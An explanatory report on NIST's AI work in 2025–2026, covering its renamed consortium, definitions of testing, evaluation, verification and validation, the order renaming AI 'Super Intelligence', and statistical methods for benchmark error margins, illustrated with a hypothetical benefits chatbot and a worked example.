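By 20 October 2026 NIST had updated both its joining page and its member list, but neither included a finished product from any of the six groups. The joining page said that NIST would give members the complete list of activities, "with its goals and outcomes". That page had also dropped a promise of openness that NIST made in 2023. It had once described the consortium's work as "open and transparent" and as a hub for interested parties, but now mentioned only the hub. A NIST page introducing the consortium under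 its new name still had the full promise.

The updated NIST list has about 190 entries, a few of them different parts of the same university. NIST's May announcement gave a figure of more than 280 organisations, which is a poor guide to how many are taking part now. Some members may have declined to sign the new terms or may still be reviewing them with their lawyers. Others may have let their agreements lapse and so not received the amendment, which NIST sent only to members with active agreements.

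### What members may say in public

Every member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract that federal laboratories use for joint research with outside partners. NIST screens applicants, including foreign ones, and doesn't admit individuals. A member has to name everyone who takes part on its behalf, even people who help only informally.

The amended agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to a set text. A member may state that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new measurement science for "innovative and secure" AI, that NIST does not evaluate commercial products there, and that NIST endorses no product, and must then refer readers to the official notices. NIST tells members that "Any further public statements should not be made" and threatens "appropriate action" against those who go beyond the text.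 Members may repost news on social media only if NIST published it first, and they must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for staff to "review and clear" before publication.

NIST has an obvious reason for part of this rule, since many members sell AI systems or advice about them, and some would be tempted to present membership as government approval. A ban on implied endorsement would deal with that, but the rule covers much more. As written, it would stop a member from saying that a task group had not met for three months, or that the member thought a proposed test was unsound.

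This matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the consortium's methods. Suppose a task group publishes a procedure for measuring dangerous capabilities despite objections from two of its most experienced testers. Outsiders would want to know the testers' reasons, but under the set text they would see only the procedure and the members' names unless NIST chose to report the disagreement.

NIST describes the rule as a limit on statements about the consortium, so members can presumably still publish their own research on AI testing. But the rule makes it even harder to tell members' work from NIST's. A company's idea could pass through a task group into a federal guideline, and the company would need NIST's permission to explain publicly how it got there.

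At the launch in 2024, by contrast, NIST itself published statements that members had written in their own words. Most were ordinary publicity, but a few were informative. Civic Hacker, a software company, listed its contributions as staff, software, prototypes and memos. Adobe said it looked forward to developing guidance and tools for authenticating digital content, a subject that now has no task group of its own.

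### The dispute over dropping "safety"

FedScoop saw the new name as part of a continuing move away from safety under Trump, a year after the administration removed the word from the name of NIST's AI Safety Institute. The National also linked the change to the 2024 Republican platform, which said Biden's order hindered innovation and promised to repeal it.

NIST's own wording gives this interpretation considerable support. NIST described the purpose of the new measurement science as promoting the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" in 2023 and "the development and use of AI" in May 2026, in a sentence that otherwise hardly changed. The list of expertise NIST wants from members no longer includes safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness or research on how people and AI systems work together. The only new entry is security vulnerabilities.

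NIST says the name reflects "newly expanded goals" and that much of the previous work will continue. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, also described an expansion in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026). On this view, adoption is now a reason to measure AI as well as risk. The task groups offer some evidence for this. One will work on a tool kit for assessing risks, another will look at leaks and attacks, and NIST has brought back the chemical and biological group. A research programme's projects are also stronger evidence of what it will do than a list of desired skills on a recruitment page.

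The membership doesn't fully match either account. The AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the research group Data & Society were on the 2024 list but are not on the October 2026 list. The same is true of Bank of America, Pfizer and the chip maker AMD. METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which all work on the risks of advanced AI, are still members, as are the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI. Black in AI and the Future of Life Institute are on the newer list but were not on the first.

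NIST has kept or revived work on the risks that most concern security officials, such as chemical and biological misuse, leaks and attacks on models, but discrimination and synthetic content have lost most of their place in its work. Even BENGAL, which has "bias effects" in its name, doesn't include discrimination among its four stated targets. "A retreat from risk" is therefore too broad a description of the change, and "expansion" leaves out what NIST removed. The new consortium may be as useful as the old one to a laboratory measuring whether a model helps people make weapons, provided that NIST lets outsiders see the methods. A city that wants to know whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly has less reason to expect help than it had in 2023.

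## Agreeing on terms: testing, evaluation, verification and validation

People who work on AI often use "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" (together called TEVV) interchangeably. NIST hopes that an international standard will distinguish them, and one of its consortium's six task groups is supposed to help draft it. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for the standard, provisionally defines each one.

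### The four definitions

Evaluation is the broadest term. An office that compares three software suppliers is evaluating them, and so is an assessor who checks a product against a standard. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one method of evaluating, and interviewing is another.

| Term | NIST's provisional meaning | Source NIST gives |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria, by a documented method | None |
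| Verification | Checking that a system meets the specification its builders worked to | ISO 9000 |
| Validation | Checking that a system meets the requirements of its intended use | ISO 9000 |
| Testing | Determining measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | ISO/IEC 17000 family |

ISO 9000 is the international vocabulary of quality management. The ISO/IEC 17000 family covers conformity assessment, which means showing by test, inspection or audit that a product or organisation meets stated requirements.

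NIST credits its definitions of verification and validation to ISO 9000, but the wording matches a clause in a companion standard, ISO 9001, which tells companies to carry out both while they design a product. ISO 9000 itself defines both as confirmation through "objective evidence", and NIST's version leaves the evidence out. ISO/IEC 17000 also defines both terms, but it applies them to claims. An assessor verifies a claim about what has already happened and validates one about the future. An experienced conformity assessor could therefore misread two of the four terms in NIST's table.

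### One chatbot, four activities

Suppose a county benefits office commissions a chatbot to tell residents what they can claim. The contract requires the chatbot to answer at least 95% of questions from the official rulebook correctly, work in English and Spanish, and delete personal details after each conversation. The figures here are invented.

In testing, the office's staff ask one version of the chatbot 400 rulebook questions, once each, and compare its answers with a key. The chatbot gets 388 right, or 97%.

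An evaluator then compares the 97% with the 95% in the contract, tries the chatbot in both languages, and inspects the server settings to confirm that it deletes personal details. The chatbot meets its specification, so it passes verification. Inspecting the server settings is part of verification but is not a test.

For validation, staff watch 60 residents ask the chatbot about their own circumstances. Only 42 (70%) come away knowing which benefits to claim. Some of the other 18 live in kinds of household that the rulebook questions don't cover. Others leave out the fact that decides their case, and the chatbot doesn't ask for it. With 60 people, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the drop from 97%.

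Evaluation includes all of this and anything else the office needs to know before it decides. For example, if the existing telephone line gives only 60% of callers the right information, the chatbot may be worth having despite its faults.

Suppose a manager mistakes verification for validation, taking the 97% as proof that the chatbot works for residents, and closes the telephone line. If 10,000 people a year use the chatbot, the manager will expect it to fail about 300 of them, but it will actually fail about 3,000.

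The distinction also affects who pays for the repair. The chatbot did what the contract required, so the fault is in the specification, which the office wrote. If a report states only that the chatbot "failed its evaluation", the office might demand a refund it isn't owed.

The office could also have made the opposite mistake. If 90% of residents had left happy and well informed, it might have skipped verification, even though residents can't see whether the chatbot deletes their details.

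Machine-learning engineers use "validation set" for data they hold back to choose between versions of a model, so a supplier could truthfully report 97% on its validation set before any resident had used the product. Validity, the term from psychological testing, has yet another meaning, so the 400 questions may be a valid test of rulebook knowledge even though the chatbot fails validation.

### The ISO/IEC vocabulary and testing standards

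NIST's definitions will have to fit with existing ISO and IEC documents. ISO/IEC 22989, a general vocabulary for AI, defines basic terms such as "AI system" and "training data" and has short entries for verification and validation. The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers how to test AI systems. One part explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general software testing standards, to AI. Other parts, published or in preparation, cover verification and validation, and red teaming.

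NIST wants its standard to provide the framework for applying the testing standards, and intends to keep its definitions as close as possible to existing ISO/IEC ones. The American College of Radiology (2025), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, commented that the outline had not been reconciled with ISO/IEC 22989 and asked for a table comparing the terms. The table would be a small but useful addition, because a supplier of imaging software could meet a hospital's contract and still fail its audit if the two used different definitions of validation.

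### Why NIST prescribes no methods

The standard would help an organisation set its objectives, turn them into requirements and choose suitable test methods. NIST does not intend it to prescribe particular tests, because AI is developing too fast for specific technical rules and, according to NIST, evaluators' methods are still changing, especially for systems already in use. An appendix would list methods, though NIST expects the list to be incomplete.

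However, such a standard would not by itself make results comparable. The laboratories that reported 3% and 6%, for example, were both testing as NIST defines the term.

Much of the outline is about why AI systems are hard to evaluate. Engineers usually test each part of a complicated product and then test how the parts work together. In the benefits chatbot, one component might find the relevant rule, a language model might write the answer and a filter might block unsuitable replies. Each could pass its own test, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will do with an unusual extract from the rulebook, so good results for the parts are only weak evidence about the whole. NIST also considers formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, generally unachievable for large models.

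The people who know the relevant facts also tend to work for different organisations. The company that trained the model understands it far better than the benefits office does, but may not know that a county is using it to advise people about housing support. The office knows its residents but can't inspect the model, which it may have bought through a reseller. NIST points out that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use and the user. The organisation with the most technical skill is therefore often badly placed to validate the product.

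There are also many situations to cover. Twelve benefits, eight kinds of household, two languages and ten ways of phrasing a question make 1,920 combinations. Testing each combination twenty times would take 38,400 conversations, and that still leaves out residents who change the subject halfway through.

Even a large test gives only a probability. If the chatbot answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, a resident who asks five questions has about an 86% chance of getting all correct answers. NIST wants evaluators to explain this kind of uncertainty to whoever receives the results. It also treats results as time-bound. The benefits rules may change in January and the supplier may update the model in March, and the 97% would then apply only to the old rules and the old model.

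NIST suggests borrowing methods from psychology and other social sciences, whose researchers have long studied subjects whose inner workings they cannot directly inspect. It acknowledges that these methods involve trade-offs. For example, the office could replace "the resident understands what to claim" with "the answer names the right benefit", which two graders would score much more consistently. That would make the result more reliable but less valid, since a resident can read the right name and still not understand that she has to apply within a month. NIST thinks it may never be possible to fully evaluate some objectives, such as ethical behaviour.

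These are good reasons not to fix a single test for chatbots, but they are weaker for simpler systems. NIST describes supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as relatively mature and having plenty of methods, and its face-recognition tests show how much a detailed common procedure can achieve there. Because NIST wrote one standard for every type of system, its guidance for all of them is only as specific as the least settled part of the field allows.

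### From zero draft to SC 42

NIST announced its Zero Drafts project in March 2025. A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST writes with public input and then hands to a formal standards committee. NIST hopes this will speed up standards and let it hear from people who don't normally sit on committees. It offered four topics and chose two: TEVV and the documentation of datasets and models. One of the other two was a map of terms for the parts of an AI system and the organisations responsible for them, which would have helped with the supply-chain problem.

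For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft, revises it after more comments and submits it to a standards body. For the TEVV draft to become an international standard, INCITS/AI, the US national committee, would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to take it up. SC 42's members could then rewrite any part of it, including the four definitions. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that, and says it will have no more influence than "a typical contributor to an ISO/IEC national body".

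Giving up control makes sense, because other countries would be unlikely to accept a standard that a US agency could change whenever it liked. But it limits what the public comments can achieve. The radiologists could send NIST a three-page letter, but to defend the same points in SC 42 they would have to join a national committee and send someone to meetings, possibly for years.

NIST had not released the full TEVV text by 30 July 2026, a year after the outline. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, said in a slide presentation from that year, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, that the text was still being written. The slides list the NIST AI consortium among the sources of input. The pilot's first full document, the documentation draft, appeared in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). A year is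 not long for standards work, but the formal procedure can't start until NIST has finished the text.

The following month NIST published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that helps organisations build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. In this draft the T stands for "test" rather than "testing", so NIST does not yet define the abbreviation consistently.

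### What commenters wanted changed

Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million public AI models, objected that NIST had looked at evaluation only through TEVV. It considers TEVV one of several approaches, along with benchmarking, safety evaluations, measurement of underlying abilities, exploratory evaluation and studies of a system's real-world impact.

Some of this disagreement is only about words. NIST counts benchmarking as a method of evaluation, so its definitions already include it in TEVV. Exploratory work fits much less well, because NIST's definition of evaluation requires documented criteria, and someone looking for unexpected behaviour can't write the criteria in advance. Suppose an employee playing with the benefits chatbot notices that it quotes lower entitlements to people who mention having been in prison. Nobody had thought to put this in the specification, so verification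 would have missed it, as would the 400 rulebook questions. Hugging Face is right that a standard for evaluation needs room for this kind of discovery.

TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) both asked NIST to distinguish assurance from adversarial work. Assurance checks a system against known requirements, while TechNet describes adversarial work as a search for unknown flaws. Both groups also asked for more on agents (systems that act on their own), supply chains and ranking faults by severity. All eight of the Chamber's recommendations appear in TechNet's letter, which has the same date, so the two letters are weaker evidence of wide agreement than they might seem.

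TechNet praised NIST for not mandating methods but also asked for a library of mathematically defined metrics for risks such as unfairness and lack of robustness, from which organisations would choose the ones that suited them. Two suppliers' results would be easier to compare only if both chose the same metric.

Hugging Face focused more on measurement quality. It asked for a section on construct validity and test–retest reliability (whether repeating a test gives a similar result). It also recommended checking whether a model keeps its score when multiple-choice answers appear in a different order. If the score falls sharply, the model probably relied partly on the format.

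The American College of Radiology found the outline's treatment of systems already in use inadequate, and the business groups also wanted monitoring after deployment. NIST mentions continuous evaluation only briefly. The radiologists warned that regulators and others in health care may use "validation" where NIST and ISO/IEC would use "evaluation". A doctor told that a program has been "validated" could then believe someone had checked it for use in a hospital like hers, when the evaluators had only measured its accuracy on stored images.

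### "Red teaming"

NIST singles out "red teaming" as a term that people in AI use inconsistently. In computer security, a red team simulates attacks on an organisation, while a blue team defends it. AI developers often use the phrase for any attempt to provoke a model into a bad answer. President Biden's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), since revoked, defined red teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws, often in cooperation with the developer.

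TechNet uses "red teaming" in a single letter for two useful activities that examine different things. It first treats red teaming as part of feeding a system the inputs most likely to make it fail. It then describes red teams as offensive security teams and recommends "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that the defenders can fix what the attackers find.

Suppose the supplier of the benefits chatbot reports that red teaming found ten problems. It may have run 500 fixed prompts and counted ten harmful answers, a rate of 2%. Specialists may instead have spent a week attacking the chatbot however they liked and found ten ways to make it misbehave. Their count doesn't give a rate, because they were looking for failures and dropped any attacks that didn't work. Or a security team may have found ten holes in the server that stores the conversations, without prompting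 the chatbot. Only the fixed-prompt exercise clearly meets NIST's definition of testing. A buyer who treated all three reports as equivalent might choose a chatbot that had fewer reported problems only because its attackers had tried less hard.

The two business groups wanted NIST to move adversarial evaluation from the appendix into the main text. That would give it more weight, but NIST would first have to decide what the term covers. If the standard made "red teaming" compulsory for high-risk systems without defining it, suppliers could comply by picking the definition that is cheapest to meet.

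### From "AI" to "SI"

President Trump changed a more basic term by executive order on 29 September 2026. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on websites and in reports, policy documents and official letters, as far as the law permits. Agencies need not alter existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

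The order renamed artificial intelligence "SI" but kept the definition in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That section describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The county's benefits chatbot would fit that description.

But AI researchers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every intellectual field. A federal report on "the risks of SI" could now be about such a machine or about a program that sorts job applications. The administration says it chose the new name because it "conveys the true capabilities" of today's technology, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for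 the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Their criticism is fair, because an agency can now call a system super intelligent without measuring anything.

The practical difficulty is mostly translating between "AI" and "SI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis for a privacy professionals' association, described the order as a terminology challenge for organisations' governance programmes and said it left legal definitions unchanged for now. In its TEVV draft, for example, NIST would presumably have to write "SI", and SC 42, whose vocabulary standard defines AI, would presumably change the term back to "AI". Someone searching for all federal guidance on AI testing will need to use both terms.

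The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI that reflects the abilities of the most advanced systems. The adviser must submit the proposal to the President but need not publish it, and only Congress can change the statute. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), published after the November midterm elections, reports Trump's statement that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but it includes no new definition. The old statutory meaning therefore seems to remain in force. If a later definition covered only the most capable systems, agencies would need another name for the benefits chatbot, because the order also requires them to stop using "AI".

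## Statistical models for benchmark scores

NIST's outline for a TEVV standard lets evaluators choose their own methods. In two other documents from early 2026, NIST gives much more specific advice about benchmarks that are run and scored by software. NIST AI 800-2 is draft guidance on how to run these benchmarks. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics, including how far a score on a few hundred questions supports a claim about other questions.

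### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A teacher who gives a 20-word spelling test may want to know whether a pupil has learned those words, or how well the pupil spells in general. The mark is the same either way, but it is weaker evidence about spelling in general, because the pupil might have scored higher or lower on a different 20 words.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) draws the same distinction for AI. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of questions that the set represents. In *New Report*, a web summary of the work, NIST warns that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure and may not make clear which of the two they mean.

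The plain average of the results is the simplest estimate of both, but its uncertainty differs between the two. Below, n is the number of questions, K is the number of times the evaluator runs each one, and p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly.

- Benchmark accuracy is the average of p over the n questions. The variance of the estimate is [average of p(1 − p)] / (nK).
- Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole population. The variance of the estimate is [variance of p between questions + average of p(1 − p) / K] / n.

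*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the second formula by treating the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". The first formula is the same except that it omits the between-question term, because a fixed benchmark's questions are not drawn at random.

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how much a model's score on one question varies between runs. It is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong, and largest if the model gets it right half the time. Extra runs average this variation out, so an evaluator with enough computing time can make the within-question term as small as needed. The between-question term shrinks only when the evaluator adds questions.

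### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory asks a model 200 questions about breaking into computer networks, 10 times each. The model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so its score is 70%.

1. On an easy question the variance of a single answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and on a hard one it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average is 0.17.
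2. Averaging over 10 runs divides this by 10, which leaves 0.017 per question.
3. For this benchmark, the variance of the score is 0.017 / 200 = 0.000085. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0092. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 1.8 percentage points.
4. Every question's success rate is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, so the variance between questions is 0.2² = 0.04.
5. For the population of questions, the variance of the score is (0.04 + 0.017) / 200 = 0.000285. The standard error is 0.0169 and the margin is 3.3 points.

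If the laboratory treated its 2,000 answers as independent, it would get a margin of 2.0 points, which is slightly too wide for the benchmark and much too narrow for the population.

A claim about risk needs a margin of at least 3.3 points, because an attacker will ask their own questions, not the laboratory's 200. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can answer more than 73% of such questions. The narrow interval, 68.2% to 71.8%, is entirely below that threshold, but the wide one, 66.7% to 73.3%, extends above it.

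The narrow margin is the right one for checking whether two laboratories agree. If a second laboratory runs the same 200 questions ten times each on the same model, the two scores should be within about 2.6 points (1.8 × √2) of each other in 95% of cases. A gap of 4 points would suggest a difference in the harness, the judge or the model version. Laboratories that used the wide margin would accept gaps of up to 4.7 points and would probably miss such a difference.

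### More questions or more runs

The same invented model shows what an evaluator gets for her money.

| Design | Answers needed | Margin for this benchmark | Margin for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run | 200 | 5.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 200 questions, 10 runs | 2,000 | 1.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 200 questions, 100 runs | 20,000 | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 questions, 1 run | 2,000 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |

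For a claim about the population of questions, asking 2,000 questions once each is better than asking 200 questions 100 times each, and it takes a tenth of the computation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar finding with real results from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score. Running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for extra questions and then for different wordings of the prompt.

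Producing good benchmark questions can cost far more than running models on them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a legal benchmark of 510 contracts that took an estimated $2 million of work by law students and attorneys. Tests of specialised and dangerous skills are likely to stay small because of this cost.

The extra questions also have to be different from the old ones. Miller analyzed DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong, so the questions are not independent. Once he allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large. Safety tests can easily have the same fault. If the laboratory had produced its 200 questions by rewording 20 templates, and the model did equally well on every version of a template, the margin for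 the population would be about 9 points instead of 3.3.

Evaluators sometimes set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero to avoid repeated runs. In the example, the model would then give its most likely answer every time, getting all the easy questions right and perhaps half of the hard ones. The score would rise to 75%, and the margin for this benchmark would fall to zero. But the margin for the population would grow to 6.0 points, because the model would now get each question either always right or always wrong. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, and NAAIMES notes that some variation remains even at zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

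### The mixed model

Keller's team also used a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of regression that is well established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. In its simplest form, a model of this kind is:

logit(p_ij) = a_j + b_i

Here p_ij is the probability that AI model j answers question i correctly, a_j is the ability of model j, and b_i is the difficulty parameter of question i. Because of the plus sign, a higher b_i means an easier question. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so the logit of 0.5 is 0 and the logit of 0.9 is ln 9, or about 2.2.

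The model is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed and the difficulties as random. The evaluator wants to know about these particular AI models, but she regards the questions as a sample from a population. She usually assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates its width from the data.

In the worked example, a is 1.1, and b is 1.1 for the easy questions and −1.1 for the hard ones. A second AI model with an ability of 2.1 would answer 96% of the easy questions and 73% of the hard ones correctly. The same gain in ability raises the success rate by 6 percentage points on easy questions and 23 on hard ones. These unequal increases are more realistic than adding the same number of points to every success rate, which would push some above 100%.

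To get from ability to generalized accuracy, the evaluator converts the logits into probabilities and averages them over the whole distribution of question difficulty. Using only a question of average difficulty gives the wrong answer. For example, the first AI model would have a 75% chance of success on such a question (b = 0), but its average success rate is 70%.

### What NIST found with 22 models

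Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and then on 22 frontier models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (an exam in several languages).

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals were far too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences between questions as noise even when the questions are fixed. The method NIST calls "regression-free", which is valid and uses the repeated runs, gave much narrower intervals.

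For generalized accuracy, the simplest method was valid but gave the widest intervals. The regression-free method gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. All these intervals were wider than the valid ones for benchmark accuracy, as the formulas predict.

NIST also found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could then say that one model did better on this benchmark, but not that it would do better on another of the same kind. Evaluators can make such comparisons more precise by subtracting the two models' scores question by question, as Miller recommends, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. In one of his calculations, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, this cut the variance of the difference by a third.

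A GLMM also provides information about the questions. NIST found that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the models got wrong. Models and people may find different things hard, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, an evaluator who wants a "hard" subset of a benchmark should not rely on the writers' labels.

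Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have similar average scores but differ in how the scores vary. A set of the models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On "Penguins in a Table", the models were more consistent when asked the same question again, but did much better on some questions than on others. On "Formal Fallacies", more of the variation came from the same model giving different answers to the same question.

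In an extreme version of the penguin pattern, a model would always get the same 83% of questions right and the same 17% wrong. Its developer could find the 17% and work on them, and a buyer could avoid using the model for such questions. In an extreme version of the fallacy pattern, the model would have an 83% chance of getting each question right, and nobody could know in advance which answers to check.

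The GLMM's extra precision depends on assumptions that a plain average doesn't need. The simple form above uses a single number, b, for how hard a question is for every AI model. If one company's model had trained on question 41, the question would be easy for that model and hard for the others, and no value of b would fit them all. The GLMM also assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, but in the worked example they fall into two clumps. NIST acknowledges these extra assumptions and adds that GLMMs offer some ways of checking them. An evaluator who plotted the estimated difficulties would probably notice the two clumps with 200 questions but could easily miss them with 20.

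### NIST's draft guidance on running a benchmark

NIST asked for comments on the first public draft of AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published on 30 January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. NIST divides it into three stages. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) and *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (a group at Princeton University, 2026) describe what NIST asks evaluators to document or report at each stage.

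| Stage | What to document or report |
|---|---|
| Define the objective and choose a benchmark | How the organisation will use the result; the capability or other construct of interest; what each benchmark measures, and whether it does so directly or as a proxy |
| Run the evaluation | The settings of the test protocol, including the number of trials per question |
| Analyse and report | Standard errors or confidence intervals; question-level as well as overall results; transcripts of the model's answers; claims no broader than the evidence |

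NIST describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also says the choice of whether to allow internet access during a test is especially important, because a model with access may look up the answers.

In its July 2026 guide, the International Network (NAAIMES) asks evaluators to record a longer list of settings: the model version, the provider that ran it, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, the sampling settings and the scoring set-up. It also asks them to report the reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model put into each answer, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

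NAAIMES asks evaluators to state how they combine repeated runs, because the method changes what they are measuring. In the worked example, averaging the ten runs of each question gives 70%. Counting a question as solved if any of the ten runs succeeds gives 99.95%, and requiring all ten to succeed gives 17.5%. The 70% average therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying until something works. It also overstates how well the system would serve a hospital that needs the right answer every time.

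Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model. NAAIMES recommends doing this on different questions from those used for the final score, because the prompts may otherwise suit those questions unusually well. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score, though it notes that the percentages matter less when there are plenty of questions. Scoring on fewer questions widens the margin. If the laboratory kept 50 of its 200, its margin for the population would double to 6.6 points.

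NIST did not plan to publish the comments on its draft, so the public can read only those that their senders released. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right. In their sense, a reliable system behaves consistently, copes with small changes in its instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and does little damage when it fails. They tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary and acknowledge using few benchmarks. They are also recommending their own framework, but their basic request is sound. Running each task several times is a modest demand on anyone testing a system that will act without supervision.

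In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups praised the draft and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version. The International Network was still citing the January draft in July.

### When a test finds no failures

The usual formula for a margin of error fails when a model gives no dangerous answers, which is the result safety testers hope for. If a model gives none in 200 trials, its observed failure rate and estimated variance are both zero, so the margin is zero too. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this is wrong, since a model can easily have a clean run by luck. The formula also does badly in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson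 interval, an old alternative that ordinary statistical software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian interval.

For zero failures there is also a rule that anyone can work out by hand. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

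(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. The exact two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper end, about 3.7/n.

After 200 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1.5%, and after 3,000 it could still be 0.1%. For a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day, even 0.1% would mean 10,000 daily failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a laboratory would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and no laboratory could afford that if an expert had to read each answer.

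Repeated runs of the same prompts don't solve the problem. With 200 prompts and 10 runs of each, the 3/n rule seems to give a bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. But suppose 1% of all prompts always produce a dangerous answer and the rest never do. A random set of 200 prompts has a 0.99^200, or 13%, chance of missing all the bad ones, and if it does, no number of repeated runs will reveal them. For a claim about prompts in general, the safe value of n is 200, the number of prompts.

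A mixed model is also little help when an AI model never fails. Lowering the AI model's estimated tendency to fail always improves the fit slightly, so the estimate tends to minus infinity. A statistician can prevent this by adding an assumption about plausible failure rates, but the estimate then depends heavily on that assumption.

The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Ordinary customers may enter a dangerous prompt by chance once in a million conversations, but an attacker searches for one and needs to find it only once. A laboratory learns more about deliberate misuse from a week of skilled attacks than from a million typical questions.

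Averages also treat all failures alike. A harmful-answer rate of 3% could consist entirely of rude remarks or include a working recipe for a poison. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. The draft already notes that high-stakes assessments may look at best- or worst-case behaviour, but calls this an emerging practice.

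### Errors that more data cannot reduce

Generalized accuracy is a model's accuracy across the population of questions that the benchmark's questions represent, and that population is usually hypothetical. Benchmark developers rarely draw questions at random from a list of everything users might ask. They write questions, borrow them from exams or keep the ones that models often get wrong. The 3.3-point margin therefore applies to questions produced in the same way as the laboratory's, which may not be much like an attacker's.

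The mismatch can matter much more than the margin. If 80% of the questions that real attackers ask are hard, the model in the worked example will answer 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of them correctly. That is 12 points below the reported score and well outside the interval. With 20,000 questions, split evenly as before, the laboratory could cut its margin from 3.3 points to 0.33, but the reported score would still be 12 points too high, and the smaller margin would make it look more reliable.

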